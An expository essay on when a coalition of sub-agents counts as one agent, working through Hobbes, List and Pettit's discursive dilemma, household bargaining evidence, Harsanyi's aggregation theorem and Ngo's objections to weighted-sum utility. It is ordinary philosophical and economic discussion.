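# When a coalition of sub-agents counts as one agent, and the argument that strong minds are open coalitions

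## The question and the argument in brief

The United States began as an agreement among states that already had governments and interests of their own. Today people speak of it as a single actor that wants a trade deal, distrusts a rival, or changes its mind. But the states still exist, and Richard Ngo, who researches theories of intelligent agency, remarks in *Coalitional agency* that the country has balanced their rights against the benefits of central power ever since its founding. It could be counted as one agent, as fifty, or as fifty-one if both the states and the country as a whole count.

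Philosophers have long asked when a group counts as a single agent. The question arises for a firm with quarrelling departments, and also for a person who wants to finish a novel, earn more money and spend her evenings with her children. Some writers go further and hold that a mind is itself best understood as a coalition of smaller agents, and that a strong mind will be a coalition that keeps admitting new members with new goals. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes on the nature of minds, named this argument in the title of a 2023 essay, *The cosmopolitan-Leviathan enthymeme*.

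### Agents and their parts

An agent, here, is a system whose behaviour we can explain well by supposing that it acts on beliefs and goals. A cat waiting at a mouse hole is an agent in this sense, because it believes there is a mouse inside and wants the mouse. Sotala (2019), in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, calls this a useful way to think about people, but also a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that hides underlying details until one of them makes a prediction fail. For example, a man sets his alarm for six because he wants to run before work, but at six he switches it off and goes back to sleep. A single set of beliefs and goals does not easily explain both acts.

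A sub-agent is a part of a larger system that one treats as an agent in its own right. For example, one might divide the man into a planner who wants the run and a sleeper who wants to stay in bed. Everybody has conflicting wishes, but calling a wish a sub-agent adds the claim that it has something like beliefs and acts to protect itself. Ngo explicitly assumes this, treating goals as sub-agents that pursue their own interests with some awareness of their situation, including a sense of self-preservation. He grants that the idea is speculative and finds it less plausible for lower-level parts of the mind. A part that corresponds to a whole worldview might qualify, but a minor component probably would not. Benson-Tilsen uses a more neutral term, "goal-pursuit", for a goal that a mind is pursuing, whether or not the pursuit amounts to an agent.

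The idea that a mind has many parts is older than this debate. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed that intelligence arises from many small processes, each mindless by itself. When someone picks up a cup of tea, for example, one process grips the cup, another keeps it level, and thirst supplies the reason for drinking. Minsky called these processes agents, but he meant something much weaker than the word means here. A process that does one small job without thought cannot make or enforce a contract, so his book is only a loose precedent for the idea that minds are coalitions.

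At the other extreme stands the textbook ideal of a single agent, the expected-utility maximiser. It has one fixed utility function *u*, which gives every possible outcome a score. For each option *a* it multiplies the score of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given *a*, adds up the results,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*outcome* | *a*) × *u*(*outcome*),

and picks the option with the highest total. Take a traveller who scores catching her flight at 100 and missing it at 0, and who counts a taxi fare as a loss of 10. If the taxi gives her a 95 per cent chance of making the flight and the bus 80 per cent, the taxi comes to 85 and the bus to 80, and she takes the taxi. She may have all sorts of competing wishes about money and time, but her scale has already settled how much of one she will give up for another, and nothing is left to negotiate.

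A coalition is a set of agents that act together under an agreement but still have something left to negotiate, like political parties that divide the ministries among themselves and then vote as a bloc. The remaining term, enthymeme, comes from logic and means an argument that leaves a needed premise unstated. In "Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal", for example, the listener has to supply the premise that all men are mortal. Most enthymemes are harmless, but some leave out a premise that nobody would have granted if they had heard it.

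### How Hobbes turns a multitude into one person

The term "Leviathan" comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, published in 1651 in the wake of the English Civil War. His introduction describes the state as an artificial man, with sovereignty as its soul and reward and punishment as its nerves. The covenants that first joined its parts correspond to God's "Let us make man". His account of how a multitude becomes one is mainly in chapters 16 and 17.

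For Hobbes, a person is anyone whose words or actions count either as his own or as those of someone he represents. Whoever owns a representative's words and actions is their "author", and is bound by them as if he had acted himself. If every member of a crowd authorises the same representative, the crowd has one voice, and Hobbes thinks this is the only sense in which a crowd can be one: "it is the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented". The members don't have to resemble each other or want the same things, as long as they agree on who acts for them.

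The representative may itself be an assembly, in which case the majority speaks for the whole. Hobbes warns that if each member can veto what the rest have decided, the assembly often becomes "a mute person", unable to act when it matters most, and he denies that such a body is a representative at all. On his account, a group becomes one person only through a procedure that reliably produces a decision.

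In chapter 17, Hobbes explains why anyone would want this. People who follow their own judgements hinder one another and "reduce their strength by mutual opposition to nothing". A common enemy can unite them for a battle or a war, but afterwards their interests divide them again. To the objection that bees and ants live together without government, Hobbes answers that their private good is the same as their common good, so each serves the whole by serving itself. People compete, compare themselves with their neighbours and think they could run things better. Their agreement is artificial, and because "covenants, without the sword, are but words", it needs a power to enforce it.

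In Hobbes's covenant, each member agrees with every other to give up the right of governing himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that the others do the same. Hobbes calls the result "a real unity of them all", which is more than agreement. He explains in chapter 18 that the sovereign is not a party to the covenant. The multitude was not yet one person before the covenant, so it could not have made a collective bargain with the sovereign.

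This settles who must answer for the state's acts, which is partly a legal matter, but not whether the state is an agent in the sense given above. If the sovereign is one man, his beliefs and goals can count as the state's, but if it is an assembly, its decisions may or may not be consistent enough to be explained by a single set of aims.

Benson-Tilsen keeps the contract and its enforcement but drops the sovereign. His Leviathan is a coalition of agents that agrees on a contract for working together and enforces it itself, and no member has to hand over the right to govern itself. A *cosmopolitan* Leviathan includes a wide and growing range of kinds of agent. Benson-Tilsen also calls it a "colony", "ecosystem", "society" or "market". The adjective describes the membership and doesn't imply kindness, since a coalition could welcome strangers purely for what they contribute.

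### Three inferences that people run together

People who describe minds as coalitions tend to conflate three claims: that anything made up of agents is an agent, that an agent is made up of agents, and that a coalition will keep admitting new members. None of these is true by logical form alone, since each has counterexamples that are not hard to find.

A group made up of agents is not necessarily an agent itself. The passengers on a railway platform are all agents, but the crowd as a whole has no aim. The passengers also lack an agreement and a common way of deciding, though even a common way of deciding may not be enough to make a group one agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) reports a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, in which the citizens of each country vote on how much it will pollute. The paper tests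 whether a simpler model, which treats each country as a single agent with its own utility function, can predict what happens when the citizens' preferences change. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting scheme, which charges voters for the effect of their votes on others, the simpler model had 95 per cent less error than a baseline that repeated the old outcome. Under "random dictator", where one citizen drawn by lot decides for the country, it did 9 per cent worse than the baseline. The countries consisted of agents in both cases, and only the voting rule differed. The simulation is deliberately simple, and a failed fit does not prove that no one-agent description exists, but the result does put the burden of proof on anyone who infers that a group is an agent from the fact that its members are.

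*Hierarchical Agency*, an essay on the lack of good mathematics for a "superagent composed of subagents", makes a related distinction. It calls for a theory in which the group and its members are the same type of object, and it rejects as inadequate any formalism in which agents vote and the result is merely a contract, which has no beliefs or goals.

The converse, that every agent consists of agents, fails for a basic chess program. The program searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a formula its programmer wrote. We can predict its play rather well by supposing that it wants to win, but none of its parts has aims of its own. The claim also leads to an endless regress, because each of an agent's component agents would have to consist of agents too. *Notes on Compositional Agency* discusses a weaker version, which it attributes to the biologist Michael Levin,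 in which agency comes in degrees and a system with a score of *x* consists of parts that score slightly less, *x* − ε. The division can then continue down to parts with hardly any agency, but this gives up the claim that agents consist of agents in any one fixed sense of the word. Very capable minds may still happen to need sub-agents, but we would have to discover that by studying how such minds work, since it doesn't follow from the definition.

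A coalition needs some further reason to keep admitting new members. Imagine ten master masons who agree to share their work, to punish any one of them who cheats, and never to take on an eleventh. They are a Leviathan in Benson-Tilsen's sense, but they are not cosmopolitan. He makes the same point about minds, where the first coalition of goals strong enough to force newcomers to work for it can keep its values fixed for good. The coalitions that Ngo describes also tend to favour their existing members. Even a rather stupid sub-agent may keep its influence over much cleverer ones because it secured that influence early.

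### The argument in three lines

The enthymeme is an attempt to supply that reason. Adapted from Benson-Tilsen's own short version, it runs:

1. The goals that a mind already pursues would do better with new understanding, so they seek it.
2. New understanding comes only with new goals.
3. Therefore the existing goals will keep letting new goals in.

Line 2 is the missing premise. People who make the argument tend to say that a strong mind must be creative and that a ruler with a fixed aim would stifle creativity, but they don't explain why learning something should lead to wanting something new. This premise is far from obvious. Suppose a company needs to know some chemistry. If it can only get the knowledge by hiring a chemist, it takes in someone with ambitions who will expect a say in what the company does. If the founders can learn the chemistry from a textbook, they gain the same knowledge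 without changing their plans. The argument works only if minds always, or nearly always, take on new goals when they gain knowledge, as the company does when it hires the chemist. Benson-Tilsen sets out several versions with more premises, but in the end he doubts the whole picture, whether or not the new goals are agents.

The enthymeme is Benson-Tilsen's reconstruction of things he heard others say, and he warns at the outset that "This essay is a mess". He lists people from whom he has heard something that sounded like it, including the physicist David Deutsch, who took it over from the philosopher Karl Popper, and Ngo, whose name he qualifies with "kinda". Some of the other names have question marks beside them, and some are anonymous. He adds that he is unsure what these people meant, whether he remembers them correctly, and whether they were endorsing the idea or only describing it.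 The people on his list need not accept the enthymeme in this form. Ngo's argument in *Coalitional agency*, for example, rests on bargaining among goals that a mind already has, so an objection to line 2 would not refute it.

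## What a group needs in order to count as an agent

The argument is about coalitions that act as one mind, so it depends on an account of when a group of agents is itself an agent. In the best-known account, *Group agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies, churches and states can be real agents, "over and above the individual agents who compose them". They first ask what any agent must be able to do, and then look for groups that can do it.

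*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out the three conditions they consider necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the ability to process both in order to act on them. Only the states' function matters, so they may be stored in neurons or in filing cabinets.

Suppose a fishing cooperative counts its catch every month, and its charter commits it to keeping the fishery alive. When the catch figures fall, its manager orders half the boats to stay in harbour. The figures work as a belief about the state of the stock, the charter clause works as a desire, and the order follows from the two together. People queuing at a café are also a group, but the group has nothing that plays any of these roles.

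The group must also meet standards of rationality. In *Redundant Group Agency* (2019), Lars Moen gives the standards that List and Pettit set: an agent's beliefs should fit the facts, its attitudes should fit one another, and its actions should fit its attitudes. The cooperative would fall short if nobody updated the ledger, if the ledger showed the stock as both healthy and collapsing, or if the manager ignored it. List and Pettit accept that most agents are fallible, so they require only enough rationality for the group's actions to make sense given its attitudes.

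Consistency is the hardest of these standards for a group, because a group can contradict itself even when none of its members does. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, votes in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. The January and June majorities may consist of different members, and a third majority may refuse the spending cuts that the earlier votes call for.

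### Whether good prediction is enough

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way of recognising agents without looking inside them. He distinguished three "stances" we can take to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we can use physics to predict that a keyboard's L key will fail because water has got in. From the design stance, we rely only on knowing what the keyboard is for, and expect pressing the key to produce an L. Neither stance is much use for predicting a chess computer's next move. The best way to do that is to suppose that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and then work out what a rational player would do. This is the intentional stance, and Dennett counts a thing as an agent if the stance works on it. Moen says that List and Pettit apply the same idea to groups.

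One might object that this test is too easy to pass. A boulder does what it would do if it wanted to stay where it is, and Dennett himself is willing to take the stance towards plants that "want" to blossom in spring. Anyone free to invent beliefs and desires can find a motive for almost any behaviour after the fact.

Dennett replies that the stance is justified only where it gives us predictive power that no other strategy can provide. Attributing a wish to the boulder adds nothing to what we can predict from its weight, whereas we could not hope to work out a chess computer's move from its circuits. A further safeguard is to make the prediction in advance, in circumstances unlike the ones that suggested the motive, as Jørgensen and colleagues did in their pollution simulation.

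This rules out boulders, but not cases such as a shell company that signs whatever its owner sends it. We can predict the company's contracts very well by supposing that it wants to avoid tax, but that wish is the owner's. Moen explains that a group is an agent in its own right only if its attitudes do not reduce to those of a single member or a fixed part of the membership. A group under a dictator therefore fails this condition, and so does Hobbes's commonwealth when the sovereign is one man. The functional test and the intentional stance usually pick out the same groups, but a group counts as an additional agent only if the beliefs and desires that predict its behaviour are its own.

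### The discursive dilemma

A group cannot always form its own beliefs by taking a majority vote on every question. Suppose a court must hold a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract (*p*) and the defendant broke it (*q*). Three judges vote as follows.

| | *p*: valid contract | *q*: breach | *p* and *q*: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
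| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority on every question | yes | yes | no |
| Majority on *p* and *q*, with liability deduced | yes | yes | yes |

Each judge is consistent. But if the court follows the majority on every question, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. This can happen because different pairs of judges support *p* and *q*, and only Judge 3 supports both. Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts with several judges, and List and Pettit call the general version the discursive dilemma.

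A cleverer voting rule will not remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule for combining judgements can meet all three of these conditions and always give the group a rational set of judgements:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgements, provided that each member's own judgements are rational.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if members swap their judgements with one another, so nobody's vote has special weight.
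- *Systematicity*: the rule treats all propositions alike. If two propositions have the same supporters, the group accepts both or neither.

"Rational" here means that for every proposition on the agenda, the group accepts either it or its negation (completeness) but never both (consistency). The group also accepts any proposition on the agenda that follows from what it has already accepted (deductive closure). The theorem applies to any group of two or more people whose agenda includes *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and the negation of "*p* and *q*".

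The proof relies on anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that whether the court accepts a claim depends only on how many judges support it. In the court, *p*, *q* and the negation of "*p* and *q*" each have two supporters, so the court must accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "*p* and *q*", which implies *p*, a claim it has not accepted. In a court of two judges, where one accepts "*p* and *q*" and the other accepts its negation, each claim has one supporter, so the court again has to accept both or neither. The same argument covers larger courts, because one can add pairs of judges who disagree about everything.

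A group can avoid this problem only by giving something up. It might narrow the range of disagreement. If an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, the supporters are all on one side and the opponents on the other, majority voting reproduces the views of the member in the middle. The group might also let one person decide, as Hobbes allows.

A group can also require more than a simple majority. With *k* questions on the agenda, it avoids contradiction if it accepts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. The court has three questions, so a view needs the support of more than two thirds of the judges. No view in the table has more than two of the three, so the court would reach no conclusion on any question. List and Pettit compare a group that can act only on wide agreement to something in suspended animation, an image close to Hobbes's "mute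 person".

The remaining escape they discuss at length is to give some questions priority. Under premise-based voting, the court votes only on *p* and *q* and deduces the answer about liability, as in the last row of the table. Its judgments are then consistent, but it gives up systematicity, because the judges' opinions about liability no longer count. The court finds the defendant liable although two of its three judges disagree.

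Sometimes a group even adopts a conclusion that all its members reject. In another of List and Pettit's examples, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Suppose there are three employees, and each doubts a different one of these claims. Every claim passes two votes to one, and the company gives up a pay rise that all three would have kept. The employees could have avoided this by voting on the conclusion alone, but then the company would have no settled view on which of the three claims is false.

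Premise-based voting also requires the members to agree on which questions are the premises. List and Pettit point out that the propositions themselves don't settle this. One member may reason from the premises to the conclusion, while another may reject a premise because she is so sure the conclusion is false.

### Whether the group has a mind of its own

List and Pettit treat the gap between the group and its members as evidence that the group is a separate agent. To learn what the company thinks about the pay rise, one has to find out what it has accepted about the danger, the guard and the cost, and then see what follows. Asking the employees whether they want to give up the rise would not reveal the company's view. Moen reports that List and Pettit ascribe to such a group "an important sort of autonomy".

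This autonomy is limited. List and Pettit say that a group gets its agency entirely from its members and the way they are organised. Someone who knew every employee's vote and the voting rule could calculate the company's decision. The group's view on a question is independent only of what the members think about that question. But this independence may be enough for the intentional stance, since outsiders who deal with a company usually know its stated policies much better than its employees' private opinions.

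Moen objects that the procedures that make groups consistent also encourage members to lie. In the court example, Judge 1 thinks the contract was valid but the defendant did not break it. If all the judges vote honestly on the premises, the court finds the defendant liable. If Judge 1 cares mainly about the verdict, he can vote that the contract was invalid, so that *p* fails by two votes to one and the defendant goes free. The court is still consistent, but it now holds a belief about the contract that two of its three judges think is false.

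Moen's example is a political party whose three members all believe that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them don't want the party to support policies that reduce emissions, so they vote that emissions do not cause warming, and the party denies a fact that every member accepts. This is less convincing than the court example, because the same two members also vote down the claim that the party should act if emissions cause warming. That vote alone keeps the party from committing to such policies, so they have little need to lie about the science. Moen replies that members may lie anyway, as an easy safeguard in case the others change their minds. Either way, he argues, we can explain the group's false belief only by looking at the members' strategies, not by treating the group as one agent.

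List and Pettit are aware of this problem, and say that a group needs a procedure under which members gain nothing by voting dishonestly, which economists call "incentive-compatible". One solution is to find questions that the members care about separately, so that nobody will lie about one to influence another. Otherwise, the group can try to make its members care more about getting the reasons right and less about the outcome. List and Pettit admit that this is difficult, and Moen concludes that their theory works only for idealised people.

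He shows that a group's agency depends partly on its members' incentives. But he gives no evidence of how often members lie, and he accepts that the intentional stance sometimes works on groups. Honest voting is not enough to make a group an agent either. In the pollution simulation, the one-agent model failed under "random dictator", even though that rule gives citizens little reason to misstate their wishes, since a vote matters only when it alone decides the outcome.

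Moen's argument also requires that individual people are not like groups. He imagines a woman named Linda who denies that emissions cause warming because she does not want to consume less. She may be deceiving herself, but he denies that she contains smaller agents who know the truth and misreport it to get their way. He mentions the economists Richard Thaler and H. M. Shefrin, who model a person as an organisation with one farsighted planner and several shortsighted "doers", but he says the strategies in such cases belong to the whole person.

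People who think that minds are coalitions cannot accept this part of the argument. If Linda consists of agents who mislead each other, the objection applies to her as much as to the party. We treat Linda as an agent anyway, so we would have no special reason not to treat the party as one. Moen agrees that this would follow, but he denies that people have such parts.

### A household as a test case

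Economists can test whether a small group behaves as one agent. They often model a married couple as if it had a single utility function. If this model is right, the couple's spending should depend on its total income and not on which spouse receives the money, just as a person's shopping should not depend on which pocket her money is in. Economists call this income pooling.

In the late 1970s, Britain replaced a tax allowance, which mostly went to fathers through their pay, with a child benefit paid in cash to mothers. In 1997, Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales used this reform as a natural experiment to estimate how families' spending changed (described in Fisher 2014, *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption*). Spending shifted away from men's clothing and towards women's and children's clothing. Clothing is a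 useful measure because it is easy to tell who will wear it. A couple with one fixed utility function would have had no reason to change its purchases just because the money went to the mother instead of the father.

The evidence is less clear than this suggests. The benefit went to all families with children, so the study had no comparison group, and the switch from a tax allowance to cash may itself have changed spending. Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, found that childless couples also began to spend relatively more on women's clothing, although the reform did not affect them. She concluded that the data could not rule out either bargaining or pooling. Jennifer Ward-Batts, in a 2008 study that Fisher also describes, looked at a wider range of goods and found that families spent a larger share of their income on toys, pocket money and restaurant meals,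 and a smaller share on cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff. She did not find similar shifts among childless couples.

Fisher studied a later reform, introduced in April 2003. Before then, low-income working families received a tax credit that usually came with the main earner's wages. The average award was £80.79 a week, while the main earner in couples who received it earned £200.99 on average. The reform barely changed the amounts, but it paid the part for children to whichever partner was their main carer. Fisher compared low-income couples with middle-income couples, whom the change affected less. He found no effect on broad categories of spending, but within those categories the low-income couples spent more on toys, games and musical instruments and less on gambling. The strongest effects were on things the whole family shares, with more spending on the home and less on holidays. These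 modest effects are evidence against pooling, though the evidence would be stronger if they had also appeared in the broad categories.

The economist Pierre-André Chiappori proposed a different model, which he calls collective. It does not give the couple a single fixed set of preferences. It assumes only that their bargaining is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, which means that neither spouse could do better without the other doing worse. In a simple version, the couple chooses what to buy by maximising

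μ × *U*(wife) + (1 − μ) × *U*(husband),

where μ is the wife's bargaining weight and may depend on who receives which income. Suppose that they have £100 to spend on clothes, that each cares only about his or her own, and that each one's utility is the logarithm of the amount spent. They will then spend £100 × μ on hers. If the benefit raises μ from 0.4 to 0.5, her share rises from £40 to £50, although the total is unchanged. Both divisions are efficient, but no single fixed utility function over their purchases would choose both.

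While μ stays the same, however, the couple's choices look exactly like those of one agent. An observer would discover that two people are bargaining only when their relative power changed. The same might be true of any stable coalition, including a mind.

Even changing who receives the money does not always reveal whether a couple is bargaining. Lundberg and Pollak, in *Separate-Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*, consider a couple in which each spouse's alternative to agreement is divorce. If the mother would receive the child allowance after a divorce anyway, paying it to her during the marriage does not improve her alternative, so the couple's spending stays the same. In their own model, the alternative is an uncooperative marriage in which each spouse keeps to a traditional role. Who receives the allowance can then affect spending, because it changes what each spouse would have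 in such a marriage. Couples who bargain can therefore still pool their income, so finding income pooling would not prove that a couple is one agent.

Failure of pooling does not establish Chiappori's model either. Fisher thinks his results fit a model in which spouses do not cooperate fully and may miss bargains that would benefit both. A single person might also treat money differently depending on its label, for example by spending a "child benefit" on the children. The household studies give some evidence against a fixed common utility function, but they do not show exactly what the couple has instead.

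### Describing the whole and its parts in the same terms

In Chiappori's model, the spouses have preferences, while the household is a rule for weighing them. The model therefore doesn't meet the requirement in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) that the household and the spouses be the same type of object. Jan Kulveit, who wrote that essay as a conversation with the AI model Claude, uses the intentional stance as a working test and looks for systems where it helps at two levels at once, such as a company and its employees. But he admits that he cannot yet satisfactorily explain what separates a real "superagent" from agents who merely happen to be together.

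Kulveit's theory would also have to cover conflicts between a group and its members. For example, a company may want its employees to be more loyal, or it may gain agency at their expense. He sees a similar range in individual people. Some run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, while he tries to let his own desires "trust the whole". He would like the mathematics to express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. He compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when people knew a lot about war and board games but had no common mathematics for them.

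List and Pettit's framework meets part of this demand. A member's judgements and the group's judgements are both sets of accepted propositions, subject to the same standards of rationality, so a committee's judgements could serve as one member's contribution to a larger assembly. But the framework covers only yes-or-no judgements, not goals, and it takes the members' votes as given. It cannot represent a judge who lies to influence the court, or a court that wants more honest judges. Kulveit finds active inference more promising because it might use the same kind of object at every level. This theory from neuroscience describes both perception and action in terms of beliefs.

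In a reply to Kulveit, a writer who appears to be Ngo prefers "coalitional" to "hierarchical". A hierarchical theory could have three layers that each do something different, so it need not describe the whole and its parts in the same terms. Coalitions, however, usually divide into smaller coalitions, as an alliance of countries divides into countries and then provinces. In another reply, the writer suggests that mathematicians who work on compositional world models may need to solve the problem anyway, because an agent among other agents needs a model of the world that includes them and itself. The writer adds that this work does not yet deal with several agents.

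The most detailed reply to *Hierarchical Agency* offers a small mathematical model of "collective intent". A choice shows intent if some set of beliefs and some utility function would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or a fair coin flip, and both choose to flip. Each player's choice can show intent. For example, the first player may want to match the second, but believe that the second will do the opposite if he picks heads or tails. Picking either side would then never produce a match, while flipping would produce one half the time.

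Now treat the pair as one agent that controls both choices. Two flips make all four results equally likely, so their expected utility is

¼ × [*u*(HH) + *u*(HT) + *u*(TH) + *u*(TT)].

An average cannot be higher than its largest term, so the pair could always do at least as well by choosing its favourite result. No utility function makes two flips the single best choice, and the pair therefore has no collective intent, even though each player has intentions. If both choose heads, a utility function that rewards only HH explains what they did, so the pair has collective intent.

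The model partly answers the worry that one can find a motive for anything, because it includes a choice that no motive would explain. But its test is still easy to pass. Two strangers in different cities who each happen to choose heads would count as having collective intent, even if neither knew the other existed. The writer calls the model extremely simplistic and thinks a full theory of groups would first require a better theory of single agents.

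## Combining the members' preferences

To act as one agent, a coalition needs not only consistent judgements but also a way to rank outcomes that its members rank differently. The standard answer is still the one the economist John Harsanyi gave in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). If the members and the group all maximise expected utility, and the group respects any preference that all the members share, then the group must maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

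A coalition of this kind has one fixed utility function, so its members have nothing left to negotiate once they have agreed on the weights. A newcomer with new goals would change the weighted sum. That would be a loss by the coalition's current standard, and the newcomer would have to contribute enough to offset it. If strong coalitions tend to end up this way, they have a reason to be selective about whom they admit.

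### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, meaning options whose outcome is uncertain but whose odds are known. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms that make someone an expected-utility maximiser:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
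- *Independence*: if A is better than B, it stays better when one mixes each of them with the same third lottery at the same odds.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble between A and C beats B when the chance of A is high enough, and loses to B when it is low enough.

Harsanyi assumes that every member and the group satisfy these axioms. They must also all use the same probabilities. Philippe Mongin proved that the theorem fails when members have different beliefs, a result Pivato describes. The group must also respect unanimity. If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group must too, and if at least one member also finds it better, the group must find it better.

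From these assumptions it follows that the group ranks lotteries by the expected value of

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ,

where *u*₁ is the first member's utility, *w*₁ is a positive weight, and so on. Mongin (1994) gives a version that needs less. The group only has to be indifferent whenever all its members are, and its utility is then still a weighted sum plus a constant. But this weaker condition does not guarantee positive weights, so it would allow a group that counted one member's satisfaction as a bad thing.

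Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Compare two coin flips. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, while tails gives them both coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Either way, each of them has an even chance of the fruit they like and an even chance of a coconut. Neither of them cares which coin they flip, so by unanimity the pair doesn't care either. If the pair maximises expected utility, and we count two coconuts as zero, it follows that

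*U*(apple, strawberry) = *U*(apple, coconut) + *U*(coconut, strawberry).

When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the pair must rank lotteries as Ann does, so *U*(apple, coconut) is Ann's utility for an apple multiplied by some fixed weight. The same goes for Bob and his strawberry. The pair's utility is therefore a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

The proof also shows that such a group has to give up any preference about whether Ann and Bob are lucky together or at each other's expense, as long as each one's chances stay the same.

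Harsanyi offered the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. The usual objection, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report, is that the theorem's utilities only represent preferences and may not measure anyone's well-being. A coalition can ignore this objection, because its members joined to get what they prefer.

The theorem does not determine the weights, so the members have to choose them. A utility scale has no natural unit. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by ten, she makes the same choices, and dividing her weight by ten restores the original sum. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until the members agree on how to compare their scales.

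### Why an efficient bargain maximises a weighted sum

Even if a coalition rejects Harsanyi's axioms for the group, its members could still arrive at a weighted sum by striking an efficient bargain.

To see why, we can plot every possible deal between two members as a point, with one member's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The members can agree to choose between two deals by lottery, and the result lies on the straight line between the two points. The set of achievable points is therefore convex, meaning it has no dents or holes.

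Now suppose they settle on a Pareto-optimal deal. The points that are better for both members lie above it and to the right, and none of them is achievable. When two convex regions don't overlap, it is always possible to draw a straight line that separates them, and here the line has to pass through the chosen deal. Its equation is

*w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ = *c*,

and neither weight is negative, because everything better for both members lies on the upper side. Every achievable deal lies on or below the line, so no deal has a higher weighted sum than the one they chose.

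A reader who replied to Ngo used this reasoning to defend the expected-utility model. He argued that if two AI systems merge, they will want a deal in which neither could do better without the other doing worse, so the merged system should be an expected-utility maximiser. They can build this maximiser directly where the edge of the achievable set is curved, but where the edge is straight they may need to toss a coin first to decide which maximiser to become.

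The weights in this argument fit one bargain, and the next bargain may have different ones. A single pair of weights fits every decision if two members agree today on what to do in every situation that could arise. If they bargain again each time something comes up, the weights can change, as μ does in Chiappori's model of couples. Ngo thinks real bargainers can't list every situation in advance, so they will do better to agree on a method of making decisions.

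### Dividing ten cakes

Ngo's main complaint about the weighted sum is that it has no way to respect each member separately. He imagines Alice and Bob, who each value cake in proportion to how much they get. Suppose there are ten cakes and Alice gets *x* of them. With weights of 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, the pair maximises

0.6*x* + 0.4(10 − *x*) = 4 + 0.2*x*,

which is highest when Alice gets all ten. Any other unequal weights also give everything to one of them. With equal weights the total is 5 however they divide the cakes, so the pair doesn't care who gets what. Ngo considers this no better, because the slightest incentive could then persuade the pair to hand all of Alice's cakes to Bob.

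They could toss a coin for the cakes. But, as we saw with the model of collective intent, an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both possible results. Whoever lost the toss would also want to back out.

The trouble disappears if each extra cake is worth less than the one before. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get. With the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the pair maximises 0.6√*x* + 0.4√(10 − *x*). At the best division, moving a little cake from one to the other makes no difference, so

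0.6 / (2√*x*) = 0.4 / (2√(10 − *x*)).

Rearranging gives *x* / (10 − *x*) = (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25. Alice gets about 6.9 cakes and Bob about 3.1.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on combining people's wishes, uses a similar point to defend the sum against the intuition that it needs an extra term for equality. It argues that our intuitions about fair shares concern goods such as cakes and may not carry over to utility, which already accounts for how much another cake is worth to each person. This is a fair reply to the objection that the sum always favours lopsided divisions. But Alice and Bob now share the cakes because each extra cake is worth less to them, and the sum still gives no weight to fairness itself.

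Another reader objected that even the original example is less bad than it looks. If Alice's utility is proportional to the amount of cake she gets, she doesn't mind risk. She would gladly go without cake half the time if she got slightly more than twice as much the other half. Suppose Alice eats only lemon cake, Bob eats only chocolate, and they have £10 to share. Each day, one kind costs £1 and the other £2, and each kind is equally likely to be the cheaper one.

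| | Lemon is cheap | Chocolate is cheap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the money equally | Alice 5, Bob 2.5 | Alice 2.5, Bob 5 | 3.75 each |
| Buy only the cheap kind | Alice 10, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 10 | 5 each |

With equal weights, the pair buys only the cheap kind, and both expect to gain 1.25 cakes compared with splitting the money. Equal weights now lead to a plan that both would agree to in advance, although they earlier seemed to leave everything undecided.

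Ngo accepted the arithmetic but replied that the plan fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. The terms depend on how much it costs to satisfy each member, so each has a reason to lie about it. Once Bob sees that he will get no cake, he has a reason to abandon the deal. An outsider can also exploit the arrangement. Suppose both kinds of cake cost £1, and a friend of Alice's offers the pair pies at 99p on condition that only Alice eats them. The pair would then spend all its money on Alice, including any money Bob put in.

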